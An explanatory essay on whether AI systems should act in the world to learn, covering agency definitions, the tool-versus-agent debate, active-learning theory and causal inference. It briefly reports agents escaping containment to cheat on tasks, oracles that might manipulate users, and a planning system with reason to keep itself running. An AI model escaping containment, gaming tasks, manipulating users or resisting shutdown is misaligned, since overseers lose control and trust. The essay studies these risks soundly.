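# Should AI systems be able to act in order to learn? Agency, knowledge and control

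## What it means for an AI system to act, and the ways it can learn

An artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from data, which its developers can choose in advance by collecting text, images or measurements and fitting the system to them. They can also let the system choose some of its data by picking what to read next, asking people questions, running experiments, or acting in the world and learning from what happens. Researchers disagree about how much of this freedom to grant. Some think that very capable systems need it. The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, for instance, expect systems to surpass human knowledge mainly by learning from their own experience. Others think that systems that act in pursuit of goals are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and that a system can come to understand the world without acting in pursuit of goals.

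Suppose a drug company asks an AI system whether a new compound damages the liver. The system could read what toxicologists have published on similar molecules, or ask a few of them about results they never published. It could simulate how liver enzymes break the compound down, direct a laboratory robot to test it on liver cells, or run a trial in which volunteers take it. Each of these steps gives better evidence than the one before. Nobody has tested this exact molecule, so the existing research offers only indirect evidence, while a trial measures the compound's effect on people directly. But a system that can run a trial can also injure the volunteers, and the company has less chance to catch a mistake before it does harm.

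Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a cautious arrangement in which an AI learns from a database of chemical structures, each labeled by whether it turned out to be a useful drug. The AI then classifies new structures, while doctors run all the trials. People disagree about how much knowledge this arrangement gives up and how much danger it removes.

### Three components of agency

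Writers on AI use the word "agent" loosely, and Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for...*, criticize its "persistent conceptual ambiguities". The sense relevant here is a system that selects actions for their expected effects on the world, in pursuit of some goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it, affordances as the actions open to a system, and goal-directedness as having preferences about how the world turns out.

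These line up with the parts of the textbook formula for rational choice, to which Bengio and colleagues relate their account. In decision theory, a rational agent picks from a set *A* of available actions the one with the highest expected utility:

$$\max_{a \in A} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *P(o | a)* is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and *U(o)* is a number for how desirable that outcome is. Affordances determine the set of available actions *A*, intelligence supplies *P*, and goal-directedness supplies *U*. If *A* contains only one action, the agent has nothing to choose, and if *U* is the same for every outcome, all actions are equally good. No real system computes the sum exactly, but systems that approximately maximise it also count as agents.

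Bengio and colleagues illustrate a lack of affordances with the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis. Such a person may be highly intelligent but, they write, has zero affordances. This is slightly too strong, since many such patients can still communicate by moving their eyes. It is also hard to reconcile with a better observation in the same paper, that a system confined to an isolated computer keeps some affordances as long as it exchanges messages with its operators.

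Goal-directedness is harder to define. In the paper's formulation, a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry by favouring one outcome over another, all else being equal, when the evidence doesn't require it to. Consider a classifier trained by log-likelihood, which scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. The best score goes to accurate frequencies, so if one in three compounds of some type harms the liver, the best output is 1/3. If the developers instead count every harmful compound twice, the best output becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the true frequency, and 1/3 turns into 1/2. Bengio and colleagues already consider the doubled weight a preference.

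The lopsided classifier acts only in a weak sense. It doesn't make compounds more or less toxic, and it would be odd to fear it. This is consistent with the main claim that a system needs all three components to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most of the ways it could escape.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) offers another definition of agency, based on seven graded capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims toward light has a little agency in this sense, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner. Chai and Railton define learning as revising expectations when the outcome of a behaviour contradicts them, and they conclude that agency is a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent. But including learning from one's own behaviour in the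 definition of agency partly settles in advance whether AI systems should be able to act in order to learn. The three-component definition places learning under intelligence and leaves open whether it needs the other two components.

### Where familiar systems fall

A chess program is an agent, whether it searches a tree of possible continuations or uses a neural network to propose a move at once. It prefers winning to losing, which in this literature means only that its code or training ranks winning higher. It has deep knowledge of one subject, and its affordances are the legal moves. People don't worry about losing control of it, because its knowledge and affordances are both so narrow.

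A weather model, by contrast, is usually called a predictor, meaning a system that outputs probabilities or answers and that nobody has trained to bring about any outcome. It takes in measurements of the atmosphere and outputs probabilities of rain. Its developers score it only on accuracy, and nothing in it ranks sunshine above rain. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is also a predictor, and Chai and Railton note that people do not typically consider it an agent.

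Language models, the systems behind chatbots, start as predictors and become agents because developers train them in two stages. Bengio outlines these stages in a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network learns to imitate what people have written by predicting how a piece of text continues. The network is a predictor at this point, but the people who wrote the text were pursuing goals, and the patterns it reproduces reflect those goals.

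The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model makes an attempt, a program or a person scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use problems with checkable answers to teach the model to reason in steps before it replies, and tasks in the outside world to teach it to use software tools. They also reward it for responding in ways that human raters would approve of. The rewards stop when training ends, but as Bengio explains, the system goes on behaving as if they were still coming. After this training, the model is goal-directed to some degree.

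Developers can also build an agent without reinforcement learning. A scaffold, which is ordinary program code around a pretrained model, can write a goal into the model's input at every step, take the output as what a person with that goal would do next, and carry it out. The agency then belongs to the model and scaffold together, and someone who examined only the network would miss it. The most capable systems of late 2026 combine the two methods. They have been trained to use tools through reinforcement learning, and scaffolds let them search the web, run code and work through long tasks. Bengio wrote the post because some of these agents had broken out of their containment to cheat on their tasks.

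A route planner is harder to classify than any of these. Much like the chess program, it generates candidates, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and picks the best, but then it only displays the result. Its ranking of routes comes from the user's request and lasts only as long as that request, whereas Bengio and colleagues hold that a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of it. The planner also doesn't choose what to display by calculating how the display will affect the driver. On those grounds it is a predictor, or close to one. If a driverless car automatically follows the top-scoring route, the planner and car together are an agent, even though the search code is unchanged.

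### Six ways of learning

A system can have a great deal of knowledge and very little agency, but it may have had to act to acquire that knowledge, since some ways of learning are themselves actions. Ways of learning can be roughly ordered by how much the system does. "Learning" here covers both lasting changes to a network during training and information that a finished system gathers during a task.

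1. *Fixed data.* The system learns from material that it had no part in choosing or producing, which is passive learning. Pretraining works this way, and so would a system that learned about the liver from a toxicology archive its developers had assembled. The archive may well contain experiments that other people ran. What a passive learner cannot do is order the one that is missing. Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, compares such a system to a pure physicist who knows the whole literature and never does an experiment.

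2. *Choosing among existing data.* The system decides which paper, record or example to take in next. This is the simplest form of active learning, and it pays because some data points teach more than others. Searching the web belongs here. The effect on the outside world is tiny, though not zero: a search for one unusual molecule tells the operator of the search engine what the company is working on.

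3. *Asking people.* The system asks a toxicologist what happened in an unpublished study, or asks a patient about symptoms. This is still active learning, in that the system only selects which answers to obtain. But its outputs now reach people, and a question can mislead or persuade them as well as draw out information.

4. *Experiments in code or simulation.* The system sets something to a chosen value and observes the result, which makes this an intervention, but in a world that programmers have built. It might raise the dose in a model of liver cells and see what fails. AlphaZero reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, and according to its developers, Chai and Railton report, it improved as they took human input away. The rules of chess are complete, though. No one has a complete simulation of a liver, and the errors in the simulator become errors in what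 the system learns.

5. *Acting in the outside world.* The system directs the robot that doses the cell cultures, or runs the trial. The answer now comes from a real liver, including effects that no model contained. So does any injury, and nobody can rerun the volunteer from the start.

6. *Changing its own training.* The system alters how it will learn from then on: which results it trains on, how large each adjustment to the network is, what form the network takes, or how its successor will work. In the liver case it might redesign and retrain its own model of toxicity. This changes the learner itself, so tests that people ran on the earlier version may no longer describe the current one. The practice is a live political question. The AI developer Anthropic has asked the United States Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve future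 ones, as Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reported.

The six ways are ordered by how much the system acts, which matches only loosely how dangerous they are. Experimenting on a simulated liver on an isolated computer is surely safer than having a long conversation with the engineer who can switch the system off. Real projects also mix the six freely. Within minutes, an agent can use three of them by writing code to analyse a data set, searching for a missing figure and then asking its user a question.

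Gwern classifies actions differently, denying that there is a hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. A network that directs most of its computation at one part of an image is already making a choice that helps it learn. Gwern's list of actions therefore runs from choices within a single computation, through training and network design, to experiments on the environment. This order is useful for asking what makes learning efficient. For safety, it matters more what an action affects, and choosing which pixels to process affects nothing outside the computer.

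### Where the dispute came from

Proposals to keep AI passive are older than today's language models. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it a carefully designed goal. Karnofsky (2012) objected that the Institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, when it could be a tool like Google Maps. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a data set. An agent then executes that action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can make a tool by replacing the execution with a report.

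Critics objected from the start that a tool may have to collect data to score its options well, and that collecting data is an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data set *D* as fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe queries it may make, and that it can tell people what further data would help and why. Reviewers could drop some of the checks, one domain at a time, once experience had shown that the process worked.

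Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had earlier argued the opposite. In a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he wrote that even a machine that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think" and to plan, among other things, how it will acquire knowledge. Later developments partly support both views. Pretraining has produced networks with encyclopedic knowledge and no goal of acquiring it, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Yudkowsky's claim. But developers then added reinforcement learning and tools, which produced the most capable systems.

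An oracle is similar to a tool. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Karnofsky distinguished oracles from tools. The oracle in these discussions had a goal, either one that its keepers held in check by confining it or a carefully designed one of answering helpfully, while a tool would have none. Gwern, summarising Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, notes that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. A tool would have no reason to do either, because it would not have the goal of scoring well.

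Karnofsky had thought that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about the goals of AI systems. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), a post for the funder Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he no longer believed the experts had a strong reason of that kind for not worrying.

Bengio has moved toward systems that do not act, but he earlier supported learning through action. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018), a February 2018 paper he co-wrote, proposed that a learner could discover some of the causes at work in its environment by trying actions and observing their effects. In September 2019 he gave an interview to the science writer Rachel Thomas. In her article, *The agent perspective* (Thomas, 2020), she calls agency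 "the key to our ability to build an internal model" of the world. She quotes Bengio as saying that progress toward machines with a human grasp of the world depends on letting them "interact with the world, just like babies".

By May 2023 Bengio was proposing AI that forms theories and does not act, and suggesting a ban on powerful autonomous systems unless their developers could prove them safe. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) says his thinking changed when ChatGPT arrived and he began to consider the future of his children and grandchild. He calls for designs that "disentangle pure understanding from agency". In June 2025 he launched LawZero with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without goals of its own. By July 2026 it had a formal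 safety case for a non-agentic AI that would monitor and block other models, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026).

Bengio's estimate of the danger seems to have changed more than his view of learning. He now denies that a system needs human-like agency to form hypotheses or design good experiments, which is a real change from the remark about babies. Yet in the 2023 post he still grants that almost any body of data fits several causal theories, and that no feasible set of experiments would eliminate all but one. In his scheme, people run the experiments, and the machine reads the results and keeps every surviving theory, weighted by its probability. How much this limits the machine depends on how much a learner loses when someone else picks its data.

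## How much faster a learner learns when it chooses its own data

In the best case, a learner that chooses its own data needs exponentially fewer examples than one that doesn't. Suppose a toxicologist wants to find the dose at which a compound starts to kill liver cells, to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every dose above this cut-off kills the cells, and every dose below it is harmless.

A passive learner receives the results of tests at random doses. It can conclude only that the cut-off lies between the highest harmless dose and the lowest deadly one. With *n* results, neighbouring doses are about 1/*n* apart, so narrowing the gap to 0.001 takes about 1,000 results. An active learner tests 0.5 first. If the cells survive, it tests 0.75, and if they die, it tests 0.25. Each test halves the interval that contains the cut-off, so ten tests are enough, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. For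 an accuracy of one in a million, the passive learner needs about a million results and the active learner needs 20. In general, for an error of ε, the number of results needed grows like 1/ε for the passive learner and log(1/ε) for the active one.

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives a version of this example in which the learner cannot make up its own doses. It draws about 1/ε unlabelled points from a pool, and only the labels it requests are counted. Halving still works, because when the points are sorted by dose, all the harmless ones come before the deadly ones.

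A learner can also get good data from a teacher. A toxicologist who already knew the cut-off could teach it to a passive learner with only two results, one just below the cut-off and one just above. In this example, choosing your own data works better than receiving random data, but learning from a good teacher can work better than both.

### Problems where choosing helps less

Now suppose that the compound kills cells only within a window of doses 0.001 wide. The window could be in about 1,000 places, and a harmless result rules out only one of them. To have even odds of finding the window, the learner must check about half of the places, whatever order it tests them in. Dasgupta proved that for such targets the number of labels needed grows like 1/ε whatever the strategy, as it does for a passive learner.

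A wider window is much easier to find. If it covers a tenth of the scale, about ten random tests will find a deadly dose, and a halving search can then locate each edge, for a total of around 30 tests. When the window is narrow, most of the tests go to finding the first deadly dose. Dasgupta measures this difference with the splitting index, ρ. Of all the pairs of rival hypotheses that the learner still has to tell apart, ρ is the fraction that a good query is certain to break up, whichever answer comes back. The learner needs at least about 1/ρ labels, and ρ is 1/2 for the cut-off but only about ε for the narrow window.

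Good queries may also be hard to find. In another of Dasgupta's examples, the data points that split the hypotheses well make up a small fraction τ of the pool. A learner that finds such points needs only about log(1/ε) labels, but it has to look through at least 1/τ unlabelled points to find one.

Hanneke and Yang (2014) observe in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that most of the nontrivial hypothesis classes that interest learning theorists resemble the narrow window. In the worst case, an active learner needs about as many labels for these classes as a passive one.

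Noise reduces the saving further. Near the cut-off, some cell cultures die while others survive at the same dose. If 51% of cultures die at some dose, a toxicologist needs to test nearly 7,000 of them to be 95% sure that the true figure is above half. A halving search quickly narrows to the doses where results vary in this way. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, discusses a lower bound by Matti Kääriäinen, under which the number of labels grows like 1/ε² for both active and passive learners if the noise can take any form.

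However, Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that every class of hypotheses benefits from active learning, even under arbitrary noise. This settled a question that had been open for two decades. The main term in the number of labels is multiplied by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available classifier, so if that classifier is wrong in 5% of cases, the saving is very roughly twentyfold. Zhu recovered the exponential saving by letting the learner decline to classify ambiguous cases for a fixed penalty, so that it doesn't run thousands of tests to find out whether 51% or 49% of cultures die.

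Laboratory results also show gains that are large but usually well short of exponential. In a self-driving laboratory, software selects the experiments and robots carry them out. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected 63 benchmarks from 42 studies of such laboratories. The number of experiments needed to reach a given result fell by a median factor of six, and the reduction tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust. In one search through 2,121 metal-oxide catalysts, it was up to twentyfold.

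Most of these comparisons reuse recorded results from old experiments, and the usual baseline is random choice. In most laboratories the realistic alternative is an experienced chemist, so the gain over ordinary practice is probably smaller. The laboratories were also mostly looking for the best material, which a system can find without learning much about why it is best.

### What a query is worth

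A learner that chooses its queries needs some way to compare them before it has seen the answers. The standard measure is expected information gain, the amount by which the learner expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, write it as

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)}\Big[\,H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)]\,\Big]$$

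Here θ is the unknown quantity, ξ is the experiment, and *y* is its result. *H* is Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin flip. The formula compares the entropy before and after the experiment, averaging over the results the learner thinks possible.

Suppose the cut-off is equally likely to lie in any of eight dose ranges, so the learner starts with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. It can test at the boundary between the fourth and fifth ranges, or between the first and second.

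- *Testing in the middle.* Whether the cells die or survive, four ranges remain, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The gain is 1 bit for certain.
- *Testing near the bottom.* With probability 1/8 the cells die, and the learner has found the range, for a gain of 3 bits. With probability 7/8 they survive and seven ranges remain, for a gain of 3 − log₂ 7, or about 0.19 bits. The expected gain is 3/8 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits.

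The middle test's expected gain is nearly twice as large. If it gave the wrong answer one time in ten, its expected gain would fall to about 0.53 bits, slightly below that of a reliable test near the bottom. A test with purely random results would have a gain of zero, even though nobody could predict them. A learner that maximises information gain therefore ignores pure noise, while one that looked for surprising results would seek it out.

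The best second test depends on the result of the first. If the cells die at the middle boundary, the learner should test between the second and third ranges, and if they survive, between the sixth and seventh. Continuing this way, it always finds the right range in three tests. A plan fixed in advance has to include all seven boundaries, because if it left one out, the learner couldn't tell apart the ranges on either side. Guillory and Bilmes (2010), in *Interactive Submodular Set Cover*, give the general version of this example, in which binary search picks out one of 2<sup>k</sup> hypotheses in about *k* queries, while a fixed plan needs about 2<sup>k</sup>.

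Choosing in sequence has a large advantage here because the learner can infer many results from one. If the cells survive one dose, they will survive every lower dose. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) contains a problem of this kind with *n* possible queries, in which the best fixed plan needs on the order of *n*/log *n* times as many queries as the best adaptive one. The advantage is small when results are independent. If an engineer installs sensors one at a time and each may fail independently, a failure affects where the next sensor would be most useful but not how likely it is to work. For a family of problems like this, *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) proves that the best adaptive strategy beats the best fixed plan by a factor of at most *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58.

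Choosing in sequence has drawbacks. A technician can test all seven boundaries in one night, while the three adaptive tests take three nights. The calculation can also take a great deal of computing power, as Rainforth and colleagues explain, and its usefulness depends on how well the learner's model fits reality. A learner that assumes a single cut-off, and sees cells survive at 0.5, will never test a lower dose again. If the compound also kills cells in a window 0.02 wide around a dose of 0.2, the learner will miss those deaths. A passive learner with 1,000 random results would see about 20 deaths in that window.

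### Gwern's argument that agents will know more

Gwern draws on results like these to argue that agency makes systems more intelligent. The first premise is that choices about data, computation and training are themselves actions, and that systems learn better when they make these choices well. The second is that an agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool and will beat it wherever acting helps. Gwern concludes that the best agents will know more than the best tools. A separate, economic argument is that customers will prefer systems that act for them.

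There is plenty of evidence that such choices help. Some networks compute for longer on harder inputs, and some training programs adjust the size of their updates. A classifier that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat does better if it can request more photographs of cats. Researchers have also trained a system to query a video search engine for the clips it would learn most from.

The weak point of this premise is the word "action", since many of the choices it covers affect nothing outside the computer. One of Gwern's main examples is attention, the mechanism by which a network learns which parts of its input to weigh most heavily. Language models use attention throughout, yet after pretraining they are still predictors. The premise therefore supports building more choice into tools as much as it supports replacing them with agents.

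One of Gwern's examples also suggests that a little choice can bring most of the benefit. If customers join the shorter of two randomly picked queues, instead of a single random queue, the longest delay falls dramatically. Letting them compare three or more queues adds little. If learning is similar, a system with a short list of permitted queries could get much of the benefit that an unrestricted agent would get, but the two cases may differ.

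The premise that an agent can match any tool rests on a fact about sets. Let *T* be the strategies open to a tool, *A* the larger set open to an agent, and *U* the score that each strategy would earn. Then

$$\max_{a \in A} U(a) \;\geq\; \max_{a \in T} U(a) \qquad \text{because } T \subseteq A$$

This is true, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. A fixed plan is also a special case of an adaptive one, yet in the sensor problem adapting improves the result by a factor of at most 1.58.

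The inequality also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best strategy in the larger set. Gwern acknowledges this by requiring enough data for the agent to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough future for it to benefit from exploring. The system needs data and computation to learn how to make each additional choice. Gwern accepts that agents can need far more computation to train, and sometimes more data, but expects them to perform better eventually. When data or computation is limited, the simpler system may well learn more.

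Exploration is also a problem when mistakes are permanent. An agent may have to try an action to find out that it is useless or harmful, and if the action injures a volunteer, later learning does not make up for the injury.

The inequality also holds only for the score *U*, which can leave out things that people care about. Suppose that reading the literature would let a system predict toxicity with 80% accuracy, while running a trial would raise this to 95% but injure some volunteers. If its developers score it on accuracy alone, the system will run the trial, even though it could decline to. To make the larger set of options safe, the developers would have to include injuries in the score and give them the right weight. They don't need to do this if the system has no access to volunteers.

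Gwern's conclusion is strongest for subjects where existing data leave out what matters most. A data set of random robot-arm movements will probably contain no successful grip, because a grip takes a long series of precise movements. An agent can try its best guess, see how it fails, and try a better one. Records of experts at work leave out the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them. A system that learns only from these records gets no examples of those mistakes or of how to recover from them.

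But a tool can get more useful data if people measure what it recommends next, as Karnofsky proposed. Gwern argues that collecting more data would mostly supply more of the same, which is right if people keep collecting it in the same way. In the cut-off example, a program could choose each dose and a technician could run the test, and ten tests would still be enough. Relying on people is slower, and while a technician can manage ten rounds, the many thousands of attempts that a robot arm may need would be impractical. How much more slowly a tool learns than an agent therefore depends largely on how many rounds of tests the problem takes and how quickly people can return the results.

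### The reply from static prediction

Other researchers agree that agents are useful and that companies will build them, but deny that agency is the main source of intelligence. They think that predicting a very large, fixed body of data is the most efficient known way to turn computation into ability, and that later training only adapts that ability to a purpose, such as holding a conversation. The first widely used chatbots fit this description well, since pretraining used nearly all of the computation that went into them.

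One reason fixed data can work so well may be that people have already chosen what goes into it, like the teacher who hands over two results. Text isn't a random sample of the world, because scientists write about the experiments they thought worth running and textbook authors select the examples that teach best. A language model learns from the results of billions of choices that people made about what to investigate. The text also leaves things out, including failed experiments that nobody wrote up.

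*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that the later stages of training have started to use as much computation as pretraining, and even more. Those stages include training on carefully selected data as well as reinforcement learning, so not all of this computation goes to learning from action. The paper also cites an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Data that systems generate through their own interactions are one possible replacement, and if developers come to depend on them, the case for static prediction will weaken.

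Reinforcement learning improves performance on some tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two language models that went through a stage of reinforcement learning, which cost 2.6 million dollars for the larger one. During this training, the larger model's score on a programming benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. Those are big gains, though both models could already do about half of the benchmark beforehand.

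In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) show more clearly what each stage contributes by controlling the whole training of small language models on chess. The models first learned to predict the moves in human games, then studied worked examples of reasoning about chess puzzles. Finally, they practised on puzzles by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a completely correct solution.

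Models that were better at predicting human games were usually also better at solving puzzles after reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during practice. But as the total budget grew, the best share to spend on practice grew too, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A larger model tested on mathematics benefited from longer pretraining in the same way.

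Shen and colleagues also looked at whether the models learned anything new from practice. On easy puzzles, practice mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, and sometimes reinforced wrong ones. The models became much better at solving a puzzle on a single attempt. But when they had 16 attempts at each puzzle, all except the smallest model solved barely more puzzles than before. Much of the gain was therefore in reliability. Further pretraining was often a better way to widen the range of puzzles a model could solve.

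These results support the claim by defenders of static prediction that the ability starts there. Shen and colleagues note that training a language model by experience alone is not yet practical, because a network that produces random text almost never earns a reward. But the later training is no longer a light adjustment. Gwern was right that systems gain from data they produce themselves, and the gain seems to matter more as budgets grow. In the chess experiment, though, the system produced that data by attempting puzzles, and a program checked its attempts. A system can practise this way without being able to affect anything outside the computer.

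### Choosing data without preferring an outcome

Choosing its own data need not make a system a dangerous kind of agent. The learner that looks for the cut-off selects tests for their expected effect on its own uncertainty. In the framework that Rainforth and colleagues describe, the value of an experiment depends on what the learner will believe afterwards. The middle test yields one bit of information whether the cells live or die, so the learner has a goal in a thin sense, but that goal gives it no reason to prefer that the compound be safe or toxic.

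Developers can also separate choosing from predicting. They can train a network only to give accurate probabilities, and have a short, ordinary program calculate the information gain of each test on a fixed list. People can read that program and change the list. A system that has learned to search through reinforcement learning is harder to inspect, because its method of choosing is spread through the same network as its knowledge. If developers rewarded it for finishing a task, it also has a goal beyond finding things out.

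Even the separate arrangement is only as safe as the queries on its list. The formula for information gain doesn't account for harm, so if the list includes deceiving a patient or dosing a volunteer, the program will rank those options only by how much it would learn from them. Safety also depends on how far ahead the system plans. The usual method picks each query for its immediate information gain, but a system that plans a long series of queries has a reason to keep itself running until it finishes them.

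## What cannot be learned without intervening

In the cut-off example, a passive learner needs more results than an active one, but it eventually finds the answer. With questions about cause and effect, a passive learner may never find the answer, because different causal structures can produce exactly the same observations. A learner that only watches then cannot tell which structure is real. This is the strongest theoretical argument that an AI system has to act in order to learn.

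Suppose a hospital's records show that half of its patients take a certain drug (A = 1) and half have liver damage (B = 1). Of all patients, 40% have both, 40% have neither, 10% only take the drug, and 10% only have liver damage. The drug may be damaging livers, doctors may be prescribing it to treat existing damage, or a third factor, such as heavy drinking, may lead to both.

Each of these explanations can fit the records perfectly. They differ only in what happens when someone sets a variable from outside, for instance by giving the drug to patients picked at random, an intervention written as do(A = 1).

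| Structure | P(B = 1) among patients seen taking the drug | P(B = 1) after do(A = 1) | P(A = 1) after do(B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B causes A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A million more records would only make the figure of 80% more precise, while even a small trial can help show whether A causes B or the reverse. Each treated patient who turns out to have liver damage multiplies the odds that A causes B, rather than the reverse, by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each one with a healthy liver multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the drug is to blame, about 16 patients will typically move the odds from even to roughly 20 to 1. The result also depends on chance, since 13 damaged livers out of 16 give odds of 29 to 1 and 12 give only 7 to 1.

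This trial can't distinguish the second structure from the third, since both predict 0.5. To tell them apart, someone would have to damage people's livers on purpose and see whether they start taking the drug.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

A hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl generalizes this example by sorting questions into three levels. Questions at the first level are about seeing, such as how common liver damage is among people who take the drug. Questions at the second are about doing, such as how common liver damage would be if doctors gave people the drug. Questions at the third are about imagining, such as whether a patient who took the drug and has liver damage would be healthy if she hadn't taken it.

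In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022) prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. Between observation and intervention there are no exceptions, because for every model, another model produces the same observations but a different result under some intervention. To answer questions at one level, a learner therefore needs knowledge from that level or a higher one.

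Observing and intervening can even lead to opposite conclusions. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps them, while everyone else who takes it dies. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure and nobody else does, so doctors who prescribe the drug for high blood pressure give it mostly to the people it helps.

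*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much observation can leave out. One of its constructions works like a main switch, ten relays that follow it, and ten lamps. Each lamp lights only if the main switch and all the relays wired to it are on. Someone who only watches sees everything on or everything off, and learns nothing about the 100 possible connections between relays and lamps. If the wiring is random, the chance of getting it all right is one in 2<sup>100</sup>, however long the person watches. But if someone forces one relay off, the lamps wired to it stay dark while the others still light half the time. Ten such experiments, one for each relay, reveal all the wiring.

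Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose half of the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and stop the other half from recovering. No trial can distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. Emadi proves that in some systems, many questions of this kind cannot be answered even with the results of every possible intervention. An agent that could run any experiment would therefore still need assumptions to answer some questions.

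### How many experiments are enough

Working out a causal structure can take quite a small number of experiments. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives exact counts for *N* variables. In the worst case, an experimenter who randomises one variable at a time needs *N* − 1 experiments, while one who can randomise any number at once needs log₂(*N*) + 1. For 1,024 variables, those counts are 1,023 and 11. If the experimenter can randomise at most eight variables at once, the count is 319.

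The method with the smallest count gives each of the 1,024 variables its own ten-digit binary number. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one variable of the pair and leaves the other alone. That experiment shows whether the randomised variable directly affects the other. The eleventh "experiment" is observation without randomising, and it shows which pairs are directly linked.

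These counts assume exact results, no feedback loops and no hidden common causes, so real studies need more experiments. But the experimenter can list all the experiments before starting. When each experiment randomises one variable, using earlier results to choose the next one doesn't reduce the number needed in the worst case. So the argument for intervention is separate from the argument for letting the learner choose its data.

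### What observation can do with assumptions

The hierarchy theorem applies to a learner that knows nothing about the causal structure beforehand. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, because much of the research in their field examines when modest assumptions allow causal conclusions without an experiment.

Time order is the most familiar of these assumptions. If the hospital's records show that patients took the drug before their livers were damaged, the damage can't have caused the prescription, but heavy drinking could still have caused both.

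Knowing how people made their decisions can help more. In the example of the resistant patients, someone who knows that doctors decide by blood pressure alone can split the records into two groups. Among patients who took the drug, everyone with high blood pressure survived, and under 2% of the others did. About 24% of all patients have high blood pressure, so giving the drug to everyone would save 0.24 × 100% plus 0.76 × 2%, or about 25%, the same result a trial would give.

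Some causal structures can also be identified from observation alone. Suppose a virus and a medicine can each damage the liver, and the two are unrelated in the population. Among people with liver damage they will be related, because a patient without the virus is more likely to have taken the medicine. If liver damage instead caused the other two, they would be related in the whole population. Observation can distinguish these cases as long as there are no hidden common causes and no effects that happen to cancel out exactly.

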